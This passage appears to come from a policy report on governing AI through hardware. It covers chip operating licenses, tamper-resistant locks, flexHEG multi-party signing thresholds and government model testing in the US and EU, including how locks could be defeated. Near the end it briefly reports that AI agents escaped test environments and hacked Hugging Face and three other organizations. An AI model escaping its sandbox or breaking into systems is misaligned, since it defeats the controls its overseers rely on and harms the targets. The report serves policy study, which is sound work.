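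Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept for that connection in three months and a more robust version in six, and deploy it within a year. The work is probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some gaming cards in 2021, because a license check doesn't have to distinguish one kind of computing from another. But in March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the mining limit from one of its cards. A licensing system would have the same weakness, since a flawed firmware version signed by Nvidia could unlock every chip that had not yet updated to a later one.

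Owners of existing chips would also have to install the new firmware. Petrie suggests requiring this by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Nvidia used similar leverage in November 2026 when it made Fleet Intelligence a condition for foreign neoclouds. CNAS's module would go further by letting a chip run only with current firmware, so its owner would have to install later updates, including ones that add new rules.

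In 2021 Intel announced a similar scheme, later called Intel On Demand, in which customers had to pay to unlock extra features on some server processors. Intel's documentation describes an attestation service that covers both the license state and a usage meter, so a commercial product has already combined the main parts of a chip licensing system. But TechSpot reports that Intel appears to have abandoned the technology, which was widely unpopular. Customers who disliked paying for extra features would presumably object more strongly to a license that the whole chip needed to keep working.

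Protecting the lock from the chip's owner is harder. Nvidia designed the H100's security to keep cloud customers from spying on one another, and the RAND report found that it does not protect the GPU's operation against physical attack. CNAS estimates that making the hardware secure enough would take 18 months to four years, which is the development time Ansari cites. It recommends starting with firmware on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, then making tampering leave traces that inspectors can see, and only later trying to prevent tampering.

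### Thousands of locks on one chip

The 2025 paper proposes to solve this problem by putting thousands of small security blocks on each chip. Each block makes its own random number, checks its own license and keeps its own allowance. It also performs a simple but essential task, such as addition or routing data within the chip. If its allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing that task and the chip's calculations go wrong.

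Petrie argues that this design favors the defender, because an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them, and then do the same on the next chip. In ordinary computer security, an attacker needs only one weak point. The goal is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so unlocking a single chip with great effort would gain an attacker very little.

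Each block would have about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. For each renewal, the blocks on each chip would together have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data. A cluster of 100,000 chips would send about a gigabyte out of a data center that may have no other outside connection, and owners might worry about what else the data contained.

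Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough. Smart cards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to resist skilled attackers, and the estimate seems to leave little room for it. Nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks when Ansari reviewed it in April 2026. The claim that the odds favor the defender is plausible but rests on analysis alone. Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could stop chips whose owners have valid licenses.

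### Twenty mechanisms and how ready they are

Ansari's taxonomy compares these locks with the alternatives. It covers seven mechanisms for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates the readiness of each on a four-point scale. A mechanism is rated "currently deployable" if a working prototype or product exists, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it is a concept with no clear way to build it. Some mechanisms appear more than once because an easy version is further along than a demanding one.

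| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud records; telling training from other work at cooperative providers; power use; trade data | Site inspections | Refusing cloud access; export controls; reporting rules for large training runs |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks; location by signal timing; chip registries; spotting disguised training | Attestation using commercial hardware | Limits on networks outside the chip; controls on chipmaking equipment and factories |
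| Requires R&D | Metering on the chip | Attestation that withstands a hostile state; proof of what a chip or training run did | Off-switches; remote disabling; licenses enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Network limits built into chips; remote disabling, for political reasons |

The mechanisms in the top row mostly gather information or support administrative decisions that officials and companies carry out. A cloud provider can close an account and BIS can refuse an export, but both act through people and contracts. Off-switches and on-chip metering are two rows down.

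This seems to contradict Petrie's estimate that a firmware lock could be ready within a year, mostly because the two have different opponents in mind. Fairly simple firmware might hold a company to its licenses if the company obeys the law and won't open its chips. Stopping a well-funded smuggler, or a government that has seized thousands of chips, would require the hardened version. Ansari's ratings also come from one researcher's reading of published work, not from a panel of engineers, and chip companies may have unpublished prototypes, so I would not treat the boundary between adjacent rows as exact.

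Ansari thinks off-switches are mainly useful for treaties between states. For rules within one country, cloud records, customer checks and denying access are more suitable. A lock would add most on chips beyond the regulator's reach, but the owners of those chips also have the most freedom to attack it. Ansari advises legislators to fund research on such mechanisms before passing laws that depend on them, which is a reasonable warning for Foster's bill.

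### One issuer, one point of failure

Every license depends on the issuer's private key. A thief who copied it could license any chip, defeating the lock. If someone destroyed every copy, no chip could get another license and the whole fleet would stop permanently. A long network failure would also stop the chips until the connection returned, because a chip can't distinguish a lost key or a failed network from a deliberate refusal. O'Gara and colleagues add that an office with this power would attract attackers even if it never misused the power itself. Nvidia warned about this kind of vulnerability in its statement against off-switches.

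Petrie proposes several protections: encrypted backups in different places, specialized hardware for storing keys, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a requirement that several parties sign each license. Backups reduce the risk of losing the key but give a thief more places to steal it from. Separate keys limit the damage from any one theft.

Replacing a stolen private key could be difficult. In Petrie's firmware design, the matching public key is part of the firmware, so an update could change it. The 2025 design permanently fixes the public key in the circuit to prevent mistakes and interference, so if someone stole the private key, the issuer could not change the public key on chips already made.

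Longer licenses let chips keep running through longer outages, but they also slow a deliberate halt. With evenly spread 90-day licenses, a week-long outage would stop about 8 percent of the chips, while with one-day licenses it would stop all of them by the second day. Owners could renew 90-day licenses halfway through, so that every chip always had at least 45 days left. An outage shorter than 45 days would then stop no chips, but a deliberate halt would also take at least 45 days to stop the first one. Petrie suggests licenses lasting several days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

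These measures deal fairly well with accidents and ordinary theft. They do little about an issuer that refuses licenses for bad reasons, because protecting the key also protects the power of whoever legitimately holds it. This may be the larger concern for foreign buyers. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one country disable their chips, however good the engineering is. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of AI treaties often take as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the host state's consent and can't switch off a reactor remotely.

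### Chips without the lock

A rule for new chips leaves the old ones alone. Suppose that installed computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, that every new chip carries the lock from a certain date, and that nobody retires an old chip. After *t* years, the total is *g*ᵗ times what it was at the start, and the old chips make up *g*⁻ᵗ of it. The share covered by the lock is therefore

1 − *g*⁻ᵗ

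Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the lock would cover half of all AI computing power in about nine months and 90 percent in about two years and five months. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, coverage would reach only 70 percent after three years. Retiring old chips would raise the share, but according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, retirements have little effect on the total because so much of the world's capacity is new.

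The formula also assumes that every maker complies. In data from January 2026, Epoch AI attributed just over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to chips designed by Google and Amazon. If the share of new computing power that carries the lock stays constant from year to year, coverage is that share multiplied by the formula's result.

| Years after the rule starts | All new chips have the lock | 90 percent of new computing power | 60 percent, roughly Nvidia alone |
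|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 2 | 85% | 77% | 51% |
| 3 | 94% | 85% | 57% |

Even with full compliance, the 6 percent left after three years would still equal all the computing power the world had when the rule began. The chips that Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone equaled 2 million H100s. At 40 percent utilization, that many H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 35 hours. Better algorithms would also make the old chips more useful. Even at the low end of Barnett's range, after three years one old chip could do work that took 27 when the rule began.

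Licensing only new chips may be enough for export control, because a company limited to old chips would fall far behind competitors with licensed ones. A government trying to keep everyone below a certain level of AI capability would also have to find and inspect the old chips, or get their owners to install a firmware lock.

The count starts only when factories put the lock in every new chip, and the stock of chips without it grows until then. At the current rate, that stock would be about four times today's size if the lock took 18 months to develop, and about 46 times if it took four years. Growth may well slow before then, but the calculation shows why O'Gara and colleagues particularly value mechanisms that engineers can add to existing chips. Unlocked chips would probably also become more valuable, giving their owners a reason to keep them running longer than usual.

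Chips made outside the system currently leave a smaller gap than older chips do. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China made itself. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. Off-switches could drive foreign buyers to such suppliers. To offset that risk, CNAS proposes letting American chip companies sell more widely if their products have the required security features.

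Ansari expects the concentration of advanced chipmaking, which makes a mandate possible, to last until sometime between 2032 and 2036. The development and deployment times Ansari uses imply that work begun in spring 2026 would make locks widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. A mandate might therefore take full effect just as other countries became able to make competitive chips outside it.

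Developers could also avoid the lock by using consumer hardware. CNAS would apply operating licenses mainly to data center chips, but says limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs may be useful if governments start controlling their export. O'Gara and colleagues cite November 2023 reports of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers. If such conversions became a common way to avoid licenses, regulators would have a good reason to extend the lock to gaming cards, even though most owners of those cards have never trained a model.

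## Flexible hardware guarantees: spreading control among several parties

An operating license gives its issuer power over every chip that needs one. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, is the main proposal for avoiding this by design. Each AI chip would be sealed in a box with a small processor that checks what the chip is doing. The processor could prove to outsiders that the owner had kept an agreement, or block uses of the chip that would break one. Several states would have to sign any change to the processor's rules.

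The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* argued that AI rules will succeed only if governments can be sure that nobody can flout them. In *flexHEG* (2025), Dalrymple, who originated the idea, asked for hardware that would resist attack without giving anyone a hidden channel for surveillance. ARIA, a British government research agency, then commissioned a three-part report. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give the overview in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, and two companion reports cover the engineering and the international politics.

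### The processor and its box

The checking processor, called a guarantee processor, would ideally sit on the only path for data into and out of the AI chip. From there it could monitor the chip's work, sign statements about that work, encrypt outgoing data and block forbidden operations. The quickest way to add one may be to replace the network card that chips in different servers use to exchange results.

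A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If its sensors detect tampering, they erase the secret keys, so the processor can no longer sign anything. A harsher version also destroys the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The designers keep this self-destruct mechanism separate from the processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. An agreement that relies only on evidence can use a simpler box that shows inspectors whether someone has opened it.

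The processor's design and code would be public, and inspectors could compare them with scans of randomly chosen chips. The parties could change the rules like this:

1. The parties agree on new firmware containing the rules, and each signs it with its own private key.
2. The chip's owner loads the file. The processor checks the signatures, counts each party once and accepts the update if at least *k* of the *n* authorized parties have signed.
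3. The update has a limited lifetime, perhaps three months, which the processor measures with an internal clock.
4. If no new update or extension arrives in time, the chip locks or falls back to a restricted mode.

An update can also change the lifetime of later updates, the number of signatures they need and who may sign them.

### Proving a claim about a training run

Suppose a developer has promised to keep every training run under 10²⁶ FLOP. It could let an inspector read its records, but these might reveal how it trains its models. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to count the operations without showing anyone the run:

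1. The owner turns every chip off and on again, which clears its memory, and each processor sets its counter to zero.
2. Each processor counts the operations its own chip performs.
3. When a chip sends results to another, its processor attaches a list of counts, with one entry for every chip that has contributed so far.
4. The receiving processor adds any new entries to its own list. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher figure.
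5. When training ends, a processor adds up the entries behind the finished model and signs a statement that the total is below 10²⁶.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips passed along only a single total, B's total would be 3,000, and adding that to A's own 2,000 would give 5,000. With separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, the total is the correct 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

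The regulator learns that the run stayed under the limit, but not the exact total, the model's design or the data. To prove that it has not secretly trained a larger model, the developer has to account for all its chips. For example, if its data center can perform 10²⁶ operations in a month, and signed receipts assign 60 percent of that capacity to serving customers, 30 percent to small training runs and 10 percent to idle time, none is left for a large hidden run on those chips.

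A developer could try to evade the compute limit by saving a half-trained model and bringing it back later as ordinary data. To prevent this, the processor would record a digital fingerprint of incoming data, and either an auditor would vouch for the data or the developer would have to wait before using it. With a three-month wait and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take more than two years. A developer that trains many small models to work together as one large system is harder to detect. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting limits low enough to account for this.

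This kind of privacy limits a regulator's power, because an official who learns only that a run complied can't leak the model's design to a competitor or punish the developer for what the model was trained to say. But the protection depends on how many questions the official may ask. If the official can repeatedly ask whether the total was above a chosen figure, each answer can halve the remaining range, and ten answers can narrow it by a factor of about 1,000. Privacy also doesn't prevent a halt, because a government can forbid a training run without knowing anything about it.

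The authorities would also know who owned the chips and where they were, which the proofs would not reveal. Under the original plan, no government would have needed this information, because the chips would have enforced the rules alone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this plan was infeasible, at least for early versions. Nobody should trust a new kind of enclosure without occasional inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations.

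### Three kinds of agreement

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two main forms of international agreement, one based on verification and the other on binding rules. Either could also include discretionary enforcement, which lets an authority restrict particular owners' chips.

| | If an owner breaks the agreement | Who gains power over the chips |
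|---|---|---|
| Verification | The chip keeps working, but the owner can't produce an honest proof of compliance | Nobody directly; other states can retaliate by other means |
| Binding rules | The chip refuses the forbidden computation | The states that approve updates, over all chips at once |
| Discretionary enforcement | An authority can restrict or stop that owner's chips | Whoever issues licenses or runs the servers that confirm location |

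Any state can leave a verification-based agreement, but the others can then respond at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect it to be the more stable of the two main forms. Under binding rules, a state that secretly learned to defeat the locks could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

They support this with a simple model of two rival states. Let the value of keeping the agreement be 1, the value of winning an AI race *W*, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe *c*, and the chance that the first state to defect wins *p*. Defeat and catastrophe both count as zero. Defecting pays only if

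*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* > 1

If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10 percent, a state benefits from defecting only if its chance of winning exceeds 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would make such odds unlikely. But they concede that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If defeat is valued at 0.5 instead of zero, the threshold falls to 61 percent, which makes the agreement noticeably less stable.

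The proposal also includes deliberate ways to slow or halt development. In one, each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI computing power. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use this veto often, but think it would help states that are falling behind make the leaders slow down or share their technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) treats flexHEG as a possible foundation for compute limits and licensing.

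A verification-only agreement could turn into one with binding rules. If the processor can block the chip's data and the owner must install updates, a later update could make the processor block work that it previously only recorded. Petrie and colleagues therefore think that verification without forced updates would best preserve the spirit of the original plan. That would help, but an owner that needs more chips next year may not feel free to refuse an update, as with Nvidia's monitoring software for foreign neoclouds.

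### What the designers say about abuse

Aarne and Petrie write that a global regime for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse in many ways". They worry in particular that the governments running it would use it for their own interests instead of international security. They propose these protections:

- Agreements would deal only with genuine threats to international security, and states could write that limit into their laws or constitutions.
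- Only specialized AI chips would carry enforcement features, so people's phones and laptops would be unaffected.
- Owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand.
- Several states would have to consent to any change in binding rules.
- Where chips needed licenses, one from any of several major states would be enough.
- Chips might always allow some basic computing, such as work on small clusters or the use of models already approved as safe.

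The report concedes that flexHEG could make reporting requirements easier to impose, but argues that a determined state can already conduct surveillance with ordinary technology. It says that rules forbidding abusive future rules would be desirable but may not be feasible. Programmers would have to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch" precisely enough for a processor to recognize one in an update, and put that definition in code that nobody could later correct.

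The promise to deal only with genuine threats is the weakest protection, because the governments bound by it would also decide what counts as a threat. Keeping the locks off personal devices is a stronger protection, since a processor that isn't in a laptop can't restrict it. The right to refuse a demand depends on the courts where the owner lives. A company might safely refuse an unlawful demand in Britain but not in a country where judges do what the government wants.

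Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments will build flexHEG only if they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that such governments would impose some kind of oversight anyway. FlexHEG could then make that oversight more private and give more states a say. This argument is plausible for a full international system but less convincing for the early versions. Companies might install those to protect their models from theft, and a moderately worried government could then repurpose them.

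### Counting the votes

Protection against a rash or malicious halt depends on how many parties it takes to cause one. Suppose *n* parties hold keys and an action needs *k* signatures. If chips run until they receive a valid stop order, any *k* parties can halt them by signing one.

If chips stop unless the parties renew their permission, a halt requires only enough refusals. When *h* parties refuse, *n* − *h* are left to sign, and the renewal fails if *n* − *h* is less than *k*. The smallest number that can halt the chips is therefore

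*h* = *n* − *k* + 1

With five parties, the numbers are:

| Signatures required | Parties needed to halt with a stop order | Parties needed to halt by refusing renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring four of five parties to agree is strong protection against abuse if they have to sign an order to stop the chips. If they have to sign each license renewal instead, any two of them can halt every chip by not signing. A chip's default behavior when it receives no signed message therefore matters as much as the number of signatures required.

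Chips that run until they receive a stop order would be safer for their owners, but the owners could block the order. A reliable off-switch therefore has to stop the chips by default unless their license is renewed, as in Petrie's single-issuer design. To make the switch hard to misuse, the designers have to let any of a small number of parties renew the license, as Aarne and Petrie do by accepting one from any of five major states. All five would then have to refuse before a company's chips stopped. This also makes a halt fragile, because one dissenting state could keep every chip running.

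Aarne and Petrie suggest two thresholds for binding rules. Every approving state would have to sign new rules, while a smaller share, such as a majority, could extend the current ones. With five states, a new restriction would need all five signatures, but three states could stop the chips by refusing to extend the current rules. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly approve stricter rules, then secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in its own data centers. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that won't sign two conflicting versions, though nobody has yet worked out the details.

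Renewals can also fail by accident. Suppose that each of five states has a 5 percent chance of missing a renewal because of a cyberattack, a political crisis or a lost key. If a renewal needs four signatures and the failures are independent, it fails about 2.3 percent of the time. With a renewal every three months, the chance of an unintended halt would be about 9 percent a year. If any one signature were enough, all five states would have to miss the same renewal, which would happen about once in three million attempts.

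States might also have different numbers of votes. Aarne and Petrie say that a state needs *n* − *k* votes to block a new rule on its own, but this is one vote too few. If a rule needs four of five votes, a state with one vote can't block it, because the other four are enough.

A fallback mode would make the default less drastic. A chip without a renewed license might still run approved models or work in a small cluster, so a hospital could keep using its AI software while the states argued. But a less disruptive halt would also be easier to order. The fallback is also hard to design, because no one could force owners to correct a mistake in it. Petrie and Aarne add that a generous fallback would make the controls less useful, while a very strict one would be little better than no fallback.

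### Collusion among the approvers

Requiring several states to agree protects them from one another, but gives much less protection to anyone without a key. If the five approving states were all home to leading AI companies, they could ban new training above some limit and sign exceptions for their own laboratories. A sixth country's chips would still enforce the ban even if that country objected. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a vote, which would help if those states could agree on how to use it.

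When updates need fewer than all the signatures, some approvers can also pass an update that harms another. Aarne and Petrie's example is a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly by one state. Because updates can change who signs later ones, four states out of five could even remove the fifth state's key. They could also reduce the number of signatures needed to one, which would let any of the four write the rules alone. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some changes than for others. Changes to the voting system are an obvious case for requiring every signature.

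Requiring unanimity prevents this, but the state least worried about AI could then block every new restriction. If renewals also needed every signature, the state most willing to cause trouble could stop every chip.

### Makers and host countries

Voting protects nobody if the chip's manufacturer can bypass it. This is a particular risk with early versions, which might run as new firmware on processors that Nvidia and other makers already put in their equipment. Only the manufacturer signs the firmware for those processors, so it would be the sole issuer in practice. It could sign a version that ignores the votes, and its own government might order it to.

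A dedicated processor with no master key for its maker would avoid this, provided that the factory built it as designed. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and foreign observers in the factories, random allocation of chips to buyers, and detailed testing of about one finished device in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one device from a bad batch of 1,000, but less than a 10 percent chance for a batch of 100. Sampling is therefore much better at stopping a secret training run, which needs thousands of altered chips, than the theft of a model, which may need only one.

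Two rival blocs could instead each supply a processor for every box, and the chip would work only when the two processors agreed. Neither bloc could then secretly permit forbidden work, but either could stop the chip by making its processor disagree, just as any signer can block a renewal that needs every signature. With three processors and a two-out-of-three vote, one supplier could not stop the chip alone, but two colluding suppliers could control it.

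Whatever the voting rules, the country where the chips are located can cut off a data center's electricity or order the owner to shut it down, so flexHEG offers no protection against a halt imposed by one's own government. Escaping the rules is harder, because the host country has to open the enclosures without destroying the chips. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, although nobody outside government seems to know what it would cost per chip. A state with its own chip factories could also start making chips without the flexHEG processor.

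In the worst case, a state would break the locks on its own chips and then refuse to approve renewals for everyone else's. If renewals needed every party's signature, that state could keep training while all its rivals' data centers stood idle. Letting a majority extend the existing rules would prevent this unless the state had allies among the approvers.

### Whether an open design is enough

Publishing the design lets outsiders look for hidden functions, but they might still miss some. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. Physical defenses are harder to check than encryption, because engineers have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure will resist an unknown attack. Aarne and Petrie therefore want states that distrust each other to design the enclosure together and justify each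 choice to one another. They expect existing processor designs and code to be easier to reuse.

Researchers also disagree about how much to publish. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), a call for grant applications, generally required grantees to release their work openly but allowed exceptions for designs that reveal tampering, since publication might help attackers. Aarne and Petrie, writing about the oversight of factories, argue that the most dangerous attackers are the participating states, which would know how the system works anyway, so secrecy would mainly keep out independent experts who might find its flaws. That seems right for a treaty between major powers, but keeping some details secret is easier to defend for a system meant to stop smugglers.

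Even a perfect public design would not determine who holds the keys. A company in Malaysia could read all the code and confirm that its chips matched, and five foreign governments could still have the power to switch those chips off.

### Prototypes and money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $1 million to $4 million and wanted working prototypes within 12 months. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a newsletter article from early 2026, flexHEG projects received about $4 million from that fund and the Future of Life Institute in November 2024, and researchers demonstrated an early prototype the same month. The article found no active flexHEG projects when it was written and said progress appeared to have stalled. Two startups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, were still working on related physical protections.

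The funding falls well short of what the designers think they need. Petrie and Aarne outline a program costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four main projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts into a working system. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 so that the processors would be in the data centers companies are building this decade. With no active project in early 2026, that goal looks out of reach. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that tamper-proof hardware could be in wide use between 2032 and 2037 if chip companies cooperated and funding were plentiful, but it doesn't expect either condition to be met soon.

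Few customers have asked for AI chips that can restrict them, so the designers hope that security and export policy will create demand. Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that countries could export chips more widely if the hardware guaranteed how buyers used them. In a passage headed "From Best Practice to Requirement", Petrie and colleagues imagine companies first adopting secure hardware to protect their models. Governments would then require it in some foreign data centers, and later extend the requirement to most large ones under an international agreement. They present this as a hopeful path to safer AI, though people who fear that voluntary tools will become compulsory describe almost the same sequence.

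## Shared model evaluations: from voluntary tests to power over release

Location checks, compute records and operating licenses all apply to chips. An authority can also test the model itself before the developer sells it, and object if the results are bad. An evaluation pipeline consists of the tests, access arrangements and staff that outsiders use to do this. Britain and the United States built their pipelines through voluntary agreements with AI companies. The European Union also began with a voluntary code, but since August 2, 2026, its executive, the European Commission, has had legal power to examine models, fine their makers and take models off the market.

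### How a government institute tests a model

Britain founded its institute in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. Neither institute can require a company to hand over a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the American institute in August 2024. The institute would get access to their major new models before and after release, study with the companies how to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in cooperation with the British institute. The announced terms gave the American institute no right to delay a release.

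A test before release usually goes like this:

1. The company gives the institute access to the model over the internet, sometimes with the safeguards weakened so that testers can see what it is able to do when it doesn't refuse.
2. Staff run automated question sets and set the model practical tasks, such as breaking into a computer built for the purpose. Specialists try to get past its safeguards.
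3. They give the same tests to earlier models for comparison.
4. They send the results to the company, which decides what to do, and may publish a summary.

The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. It solved 45 percent of the American team's 40 cybersecurity exercises, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. The institutes warned that their time and resources had been limited, and they published the figures after OpenAI had released the model. The British institute had also published its testing software, Inspect, so other testers can use it without an agreement of their own.

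### A voluntary American review and an 18-day withdrawal

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model exceeds a secret threshold, participating developers give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

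The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls it voluntary in form but sees "significant institutional architecture" in the NSA's tests and the review window. Outsiders can't judge how voluntary it is in practice because the detailed framework hasn't been published. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director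 both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market without using any of these mechanisms. In a letter, it told Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter "effectively withdrew a technology globally".

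Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence users in China or Russia might exploit the models, Reuters (2026) reported. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) traces the order to a reported way around the models' safeguards that could have exposed their hacking abilities. On June 26, Commerce exempted about 100 trusted companies and agencies from the limits on Mythos. It lifted all the controls on June 30, after 18 days. The head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

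A finding of the kind that government testers produce led to a model's withdrawal within days. The legal power came from export law, and the executive order's disclaimer did not limit it. Voluntary testing could make such orders easier to justify, because CAISI and BIS belong to the same department and a bad test result would give the Secretary evidence. Companies may therefore show the testers less.

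Congress is considering compulsory tests. The American AI Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on September 18, 2026, would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, Mills reports. The agency would test whether the models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could comply with a testing requirement and still release a model that did badly, unless the law also gave someone the power to block the release. The shutdown bill of July 2026 shows that some legislators want that power too.

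### Europe's voluntary code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Companies could show compliance by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign.

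Signatories to the code may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, according to a measure quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum by Pistillo (2025) for the testing organization Apollo Research. On paper, they have promised to stop their own training runs in some circumstances, but each company decides for itself what is acceptable.

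Access to models still depended on companies' goodwill. In March 2026 an official of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, complained that larger companies hesitated to share information, including a summary of training data that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). OpenAI later offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* took the offer as a sign of how much regulators relied on voluntary cooperation. The Commission was also pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a spokesperson's warning that, if needed, the Commission would make sure it got access once its powers began in August.

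Those powers come from a few articles in the Act, including *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on measures and *Article 101* on fines. The European Commission publishes the text online.

| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | As part of its supervision |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, appoint outside experts and require access, including to source code | If the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
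| 93 | Request compliance, safety measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Where necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After a hearing, for breaking the rules or failing to comply with any of the requests above |

A company can be fined for ignoring a "request" under Article 93, so the word is misleading. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for every offense, although Christoph gives a lower one for withholding information or access. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine, so signing the code has some legal value.

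The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may request the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and the same level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission may also require the company to turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. This goes well beyond the access that CAISI's agreements promised, and a company that refuses it risks a fine.

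The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act. This is the closest the European rules come to an emergency power to block a release. A company might challenge such a ban in court, because Articles 92 and 101, on which the regulation is based, authorize rules for evaluations and procedural safeguards but don't mention interim bans.

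A company can release a model in Europe without the European Commission's approval, so the Commission's powers do not amount to licensing. The Commission has to find a reason to intervene, and it must give companies at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. The Commission also says that technical discussions with companies remain its first choice, so that "in one important way, nothing changes in August".

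### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped during experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then said that Claude models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to a report on Euronext's website.

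The companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews article cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations might open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

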